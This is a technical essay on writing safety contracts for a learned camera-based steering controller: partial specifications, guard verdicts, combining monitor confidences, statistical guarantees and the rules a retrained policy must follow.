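Certification normally assumes a complete specification, which a camera-based controller lacks. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, list specifiability as one of seven main challenges. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, found that engineers without a specification can use only about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

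Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set can't replace the specification, because a specification has to cover inputs that nobody has recorded, while a training set is finite and may contain few dangerous cases. When engineers can't write a complete specification, they can usually write a *partial specification*, a formal constraint that every pair of input and output must satisfy, even if many different outputs would satisfy it. Salay and Czarnecki want developers to write the strongest partial specification they can and to add a specification for the data. If a requirement can be specified completely, they want programmers to implement it without machine learning.

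Preconditions and postconditions are one type of partial specification. Another is an *equivariant*, a rule that a certain change in the input must cause a certain change in the output. Salay and Czarnecki leave out controllers that turn sensor readings directly into actions, but the idea applies to them as well. If someone mirrors an image of the road from left to right, the correct steering angle should change sign:

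steer(v, mirror(x)) = −steer(v, x)

A guard can test for mirror symmetry by running the network on both the original image and its mirror image. If the policy steers 4° to the left on the original and 9° to the right on the mirror image, at least one of the angles is wrong by 2.5° or more. The guard can detect this error without knowing the correct angle. However, a policy that always steers straight ahead would pass, and a mirrored road with traffic on the wrong side may be unlike the network's training data.

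Partial specifications also have a *grounding problem*. Salay and Czarnecki consider describing a pedestrian as an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head. Code can't check this in an image until someone defines a leg in pixels, which is as hard as defining a pedestrian. A clause such as "the lane markings are clearly visible" has the same problem. A contract avoids it by referring to something an instrument can measure.

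### A contract for the vehicle

The table below shows a possible precondition for the imaginary vehicle, with illustrative figures. In it, v is speed in m/s and d is visibility in metres, which a separate sensor estimates from how strongly the air scatters light.

| Clause | Who must ensure it | What the guard observes | Error rate | Evidence | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ v ≤ 15 | control software | median of three speed sensors | readings within 0.2 m/s, if at most one sensor is corrupt | sensor tests, wiring review | brake |
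| Image has 160 × 120 pixels in three colours | camera software | size of the array | none | code review | fallback controller |
| Image is less than 50 ms old | camera software | time stamp | clock error under 1 ms | timing tests | fallback controller |
| d ≥ v²/10 + 0.35v + 2 | planner and operator choose the trip; control software limits the speed | scattering sensor | estimate off by more than 5 m in 1% of tests | tests in fog beside a reference instrument | slow down; fallback controller if that fails |
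| Familiarity score is at most 4.1 | calling code | the image | false alarm on 1% of trips; no alarm on 30% of badly steered test images | 99 calibration trips; test drives at dusk and in glare | fallback controller |
| Daylight and dry road | planner and operator | clock; nothing for water | misses every wet road | forecasts, trip records | cancel or end the trip |

The first three clauses are exact, apart from small measurement errors. The visibility clause requires a visible range of at least the vehicle's stopping distance, including the distance travelled during the 0.35-second delay, plus a 2-metre margin. That is 29.75 metres at top speed and 15.5 metres at 10 m/s.

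How well the policy steers on images that pass the familiarity clause is uncertain, so the table gives two error rates. The second comes from one set of dusk and glare images, so an operator should not expect the 30% to hold on other roads.

The makers also need a postcondition that their evidence supports. They could promise that, if every clause is met for a whole minute and the vehicle starts that minute within half a metre of the lane's centre, it stays within half a metre in at least 99.9% of such minutes. Li and colleagues recommend stating two probabilities in a promise like this:

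P_tests( P_drives(the guarantee holds) ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability concerns driving, and α is the accepted failure rate, here 0.1% of minutes. The outer probability concerns the test data, and δ is the accepted risk that, by luck, the data make the policy look safer than it is. If the makers test 3,000 independent minutes, or 50 hours, without a failure, they can claim α = 0.1% with δ = 5%, because a policy with a higher failure rate would pass such a test less than 5% of the time.

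This promise still allows one failure about every 17 hours of driving. Promising at most one failure every 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure. These figures apply only to driving that resembles the tests.

Finally, the contract has to list what it does not cover:

- wet or icy roads, which no sensor on the vehicle detects
- temporary or repainted lane markings, including ones that an attacker has altered
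- two or more corrupt speed sensors
- wind or tyre slip that moves the vehicle more than 5 cm between commands

The guard can't detect most of these conditions, so the list is for the operator, who can keep the vehicle away from roadworks and icy roads.

### Met, violated or unknown

A guard that can only accept or reject an input has to do one or the other, even when its measurements don't show whether the input meets the precondition. Suppose the scattering sensor estimates a visibility of 28 metres and is accurate to within 5 metres, so the true value is probably between 23 and 33 metres. At 15 m/s the vehicle needs 29.75 metres, so the clause may be true or false.

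The contract can use three verdicts instead. The visibility clause is *met* if the whole range is above the limit, *violated* if the whole range is below it, and *unknown* otherwise. A clause is also unknown if its sensor has failed or if the guard didn't finish computing the score in time. The precondition as a whole is violated if any clause is violated, and unknown if no clause is violated but at least one is unknown.

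The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that learned components report an "unknown" or degraded status when an assumption fails, observations are missing or uncertainty is too high. The status report should include the confidence and the source of the information, so that later software doesn't treat a doubtful estimate as a fact.

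The response to an unknown verdict can be milder than the response to a violation. If visibility is at least 23 metres, the vehicle can meet the clause without stopping by slowing to 12.8 m/s, where it needs just under 23 metres. Slowing down doesn't help with every clause, though. If the guard can't compute the familiarity score, the software has no evidence about the image at any speed and should use the fallback controller.

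Separate verdicts also make the log more useful. If the software recorded a failed visibility sensor as a violation, someone reading the log would wrongly blame the operator for running the controller in fog. If it recorded the clause as met, the log would not show that the sensor had failed.

The contract must also state whether the promise depends on the actual conditions or on the guard's verdict about them. Suppose the guard reports that visibility is sufficient, the vehicle leaves its lane, and investigators later find that visibility was only 20 metres. If the promise depends on the actual visibility, the makers are not responsible, even though the operator had no way to know the verdict was wrong. Meyer's good-faith rule supports tying the promise to the verdict. The makers then bear the risk of wrong verdicts, which they are best placed to reduce because they chose the sensor.

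### Combining uncertain clauses

Using only three verdicts discards some information, because 51% and 94% confidence can both count as unknown. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) uses probabilities instead, for a system already proved safe under certain assumptions. Each assumption has its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption is true. A formula then combines these estimates into a single confidence that the proof applies.

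The assumptions must be *sufficient*, meaning that the safety proof succeeds whenever they are true, and *safety-relevant*, meaning that the system is rarely safe when they are false. If they are not safety-relevant, low confidence in them means only that the proof may not apply. For example, the vehicle's daylight clause is a poor predictor of safety if the policy usually steers well at dusk.

#### The three-part error bound

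A monitor is well calibrated if, among all the times it reports 80%, the assumption is true about 80% of the time. Its expected calibration error is the average gap between the reported confidence and the actual frequency. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that

calibration error for safety ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃

where

- e₁ bounds the chance that the real system is safe when it behaves in a way that the model leaves out
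- e₂ bounds the chance that the modelled system is safe when the assumptions are false
- e₃ is the monitor's calibration error for the assumptions

The proof uses the fact that the assumptions guarantee safety, so the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. The two probabilities differ by the chance that the system is safe although the assumptions are false, which is at most e₁ + e₂. The monitor's own error adds at most e₃.

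An underconfident monitor causes unnecessary alarms, but an overconfident one can cause accidents. If the monitor never overstates the probability that the assumptions hold by more than some amount, it never overstates the probability of safety by more than that amount. This bound requires only that the assumptions be sufficient for safety, so it holds even if the vehicle is often safe outside its domain.

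#### Multiplying confidences

For two assumptions that must both be true, the simplest formula is the product

M = M₁ × M₂

where M₁ and M₂ are the confidences from the two monitors. Suppose the makers add a detector for wet roads. If the visibility monitor reports 95% and the wetness monitor reports 90%, the product is 85.5%.

Ruchkin and colleagues bound the product's calibration error for two assumptions. If the monitors' largest calibration errors are a and b, the bound is the larger of 4ab and

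√(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + a + b + ab.

With a = b = 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.3 for each monitor, the bound is about 0.19. The bound can be very loose because a monitor whose output switches between values near 0 and values near 1 has high variance. For example, two perfect monitors that each report 1 half the time and 0 otherwise each have a variance of 0.25, so the bound is 0.25 even though their product is never wrong.

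The proof also requires the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known. Ruchkin and colleagues call this conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of violations. But when two clauses must both be true, a shared cause makes the product of their probabilities too low, which is a safe error. If rain violates both the visibility clause and the dry-road clause 10% of the time, and nothing else violates either, both are true 90% of the time, but the product is 81%.

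A shared cause of failure is dangerous when the contract requires only one of two components to work, because assuming independence then overstates reliability. For example, if two position sensors each work 90% of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If every failure comes from glare that disables both sensors at once, at least one works only 90% of the time.

#### A mountain car and an underwater vehicle

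Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, a car with a weak engine has to swing back and forth in a valley to gain speed, and counts as safe if it reaches the top of the hill within 110 steps. One assumption limits the car's starting position and the noise in its sensors. The other requires the car's motion to match the verified model, and some runs violated this assumption by using a steeper hill.

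In the second, an underwater vehicle follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. The first assumption limits the vehicle's distance and heading, and the second assumption again requires it to move as the model predicts. In about a third of the runs, a fin could get stuck and limit how sharply the vehicle turned.

The assumptions predicted safety well. When they did not hold, 18% of the mountain-car runs and 6% of the underwater-vehicle runs were still safe. The table gives each confidence's AUROC (AUC in the paper) for predicting safety.

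| Confidence | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor of the state or starting conditions alone | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| Monitor of the motion alone | 0.674 | 0.659 |
| Weighted average | 0.742 | 0.807 |
| Product | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.760 | 0.917 |

The product beat both single monitors in each study, but it only narrowly beat the better one for the underwater vehicle. The Bayesian combination did much better on that vehicle, but it needs recordings of both monitors and both assumptions together. The product lets separate teams develop their monitors independently.

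The error bound held but was loose. For the mountain car, e₁ + e₂ must be at least 0.18, and the product's calibration error for the assumptions was 0.087, so the bound can't be lower than about 0.27. The measured error for safety was 0.13. For the underwater vehicle, the bound can't be lower than about 0.17, and the measured error was 0.11.

An average error of 0.13 is too large for a contract that promises 99.9%. In both studies, the product overstated the actual frequency of safety by about 18 percentage points in the worst confidence range. Recalibrating the monitors to penalise overconfidence solved the problem for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed the mountain car's result. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning and not as the final test of safety. The imaginary vehicle, for example, could slow down when the product falls, before any clause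 is clearly violated.

### When the makers retrain the policy

A contract should survive an update. In Eiffel, a programmer can replace a routine with a new version, and the caller may not know which version runs. Meyer compares this to subcontracting. The customer has read only the original contract, so the subcontractor has to honour it. The new version may therefore weaken the precondition or strengthen the postcondition, but it may not do the reverse:

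old precondition ⇒ new precondition

new postcondition ⇒ old postcondition

If the makers install a retrained policy overnight, it may accept more inputs than the old one but not fewer. For example, they may raise the speed limit from 15 to 18 m/s but not lower it to 12 m/s, because an operator may have planned trips at 14 m/s. For exact clauses, anyone can check this by comparing the numbers.

#### How more data can narrow a learned clause

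A familiarity clause is harder to check. Suppose a simple guard scores an image by how far its brightness is from the training average of 100. The old training images have a standard deviation of 10, so a threshold of about 25.8 accepts 99% of them. The guard then accepts brightness from about 74 to 126.

The makers then collect three times as many new images, all in steady midday light, with the same average brightness and a standard deviation of 5. They keep the old images and again choose the threshold that accepts 99% of all the training data. The threshold falls to about 20.5, so the guard now accepts brightness from 79.5 to 120.5. An image with a brightness of 124 now fails, although it passed before the update and the makers only added data. On images like the old ones, the false-alarm rate has risen from 1% to 4%.

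Here the makers can see the problem by comparing two ranges. With a score from a network's hidden layers, retraining changes the score as well. To prove the substitution rule, they would have to show for every possible image that

s_old(x) ≤ τ_old ⇒ s_new(x) ≤ τ_new

which is a verification problem about two networks at once, with 57,600 numbers as input.

Eiffel satisfies the rule automatically by using "or" to join the new version's clause, which begins with `require else`, to the old precondition. The vehicle's guard would then accept an image if either the old or the new test accepts it. If the old score uses the old network's activity, the vehicle has to keep running that network. The new policy must also steer well on every image that only the old test accepts, and joining the conditions provides no evidence that it does.

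#### A statistical version of the rule

Testing can support a weaker claim. The makers can run the new guard on 10,000 independent recorded images that the old guard accepted. If it accepts them all, the makers can be 95% confident that it rejects at most 0.03% of such images. At 20 images a second, that limit still allows about 20 rejections an hour. The result applies only to conditions like those in the recordings.

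The postcondition needs a similar test. Suppose the old policy steers badly on 50 of 10,000 images and the new one on 30, but 20 of those 30 are images that the old policy handled well. The new policy is probably an acceptable substitute if the contract promises an error rate of at most 0.5%. But if the 20 new errors come from a junction where an operator relies on good steering, the update makes steering worse for that operator. The makers therefore need to compare the policies by place and condition as well as overall.

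If the new policy fails these comparisons, the makers can still release it, but under a new contract that the operator has to read and accept. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping contracts as versioned documents that change with the model, the training data and the operational domain. A log entry should then record the contract's version along with the clause, the verdict and the measured value, so that people can later tell which threshold a familiarity score of 4.0 had to meet.

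### What the contract adds to monitoring

One could object that a contract with estimated clauses is no different from monitoring. The vehicle computes the same score, compares it with the same threshold and switches to the same fallback controller whether or not anyone calls the threshold a precondition. The word "contract" may even mislead readers, who associate it with proof and might take "met" to mean "safe".

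A contract states what the operator, the calling code and the makers must each do when an alarm goes off, for example at dusk. A monitor alone doesn't assign these duties. However, writing a contract doesn't help a guard detect any more bad images.

A contract also changes what counts as a defect in the monitoring system. If a retrained guard rejects 4% of the images that the old one accepted, the makers have narrowed the precondition and must tell the operator. Without a contract, a monitoring team might treat the same change as ordinary tuning. A contract also lets anyone considering the policy for a new site check the site against the written clauses and exclusions before the first drive. The people who planned Ariane 5's trajectory could not make such a check because the reused software's limit was unstated.

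Readers may trust a contract too much, which is why each clause should come with its error rate and evidence. A reader who sees that the familiarity test raised no alarm on 30% of badly steered test images is unlikely to mistake it for a proof. The objection does hold against a contract with no postcondition, because if the makers accept no responsibility for the steering even when every clause is met, they have written a monitoring plan rather than a contract.
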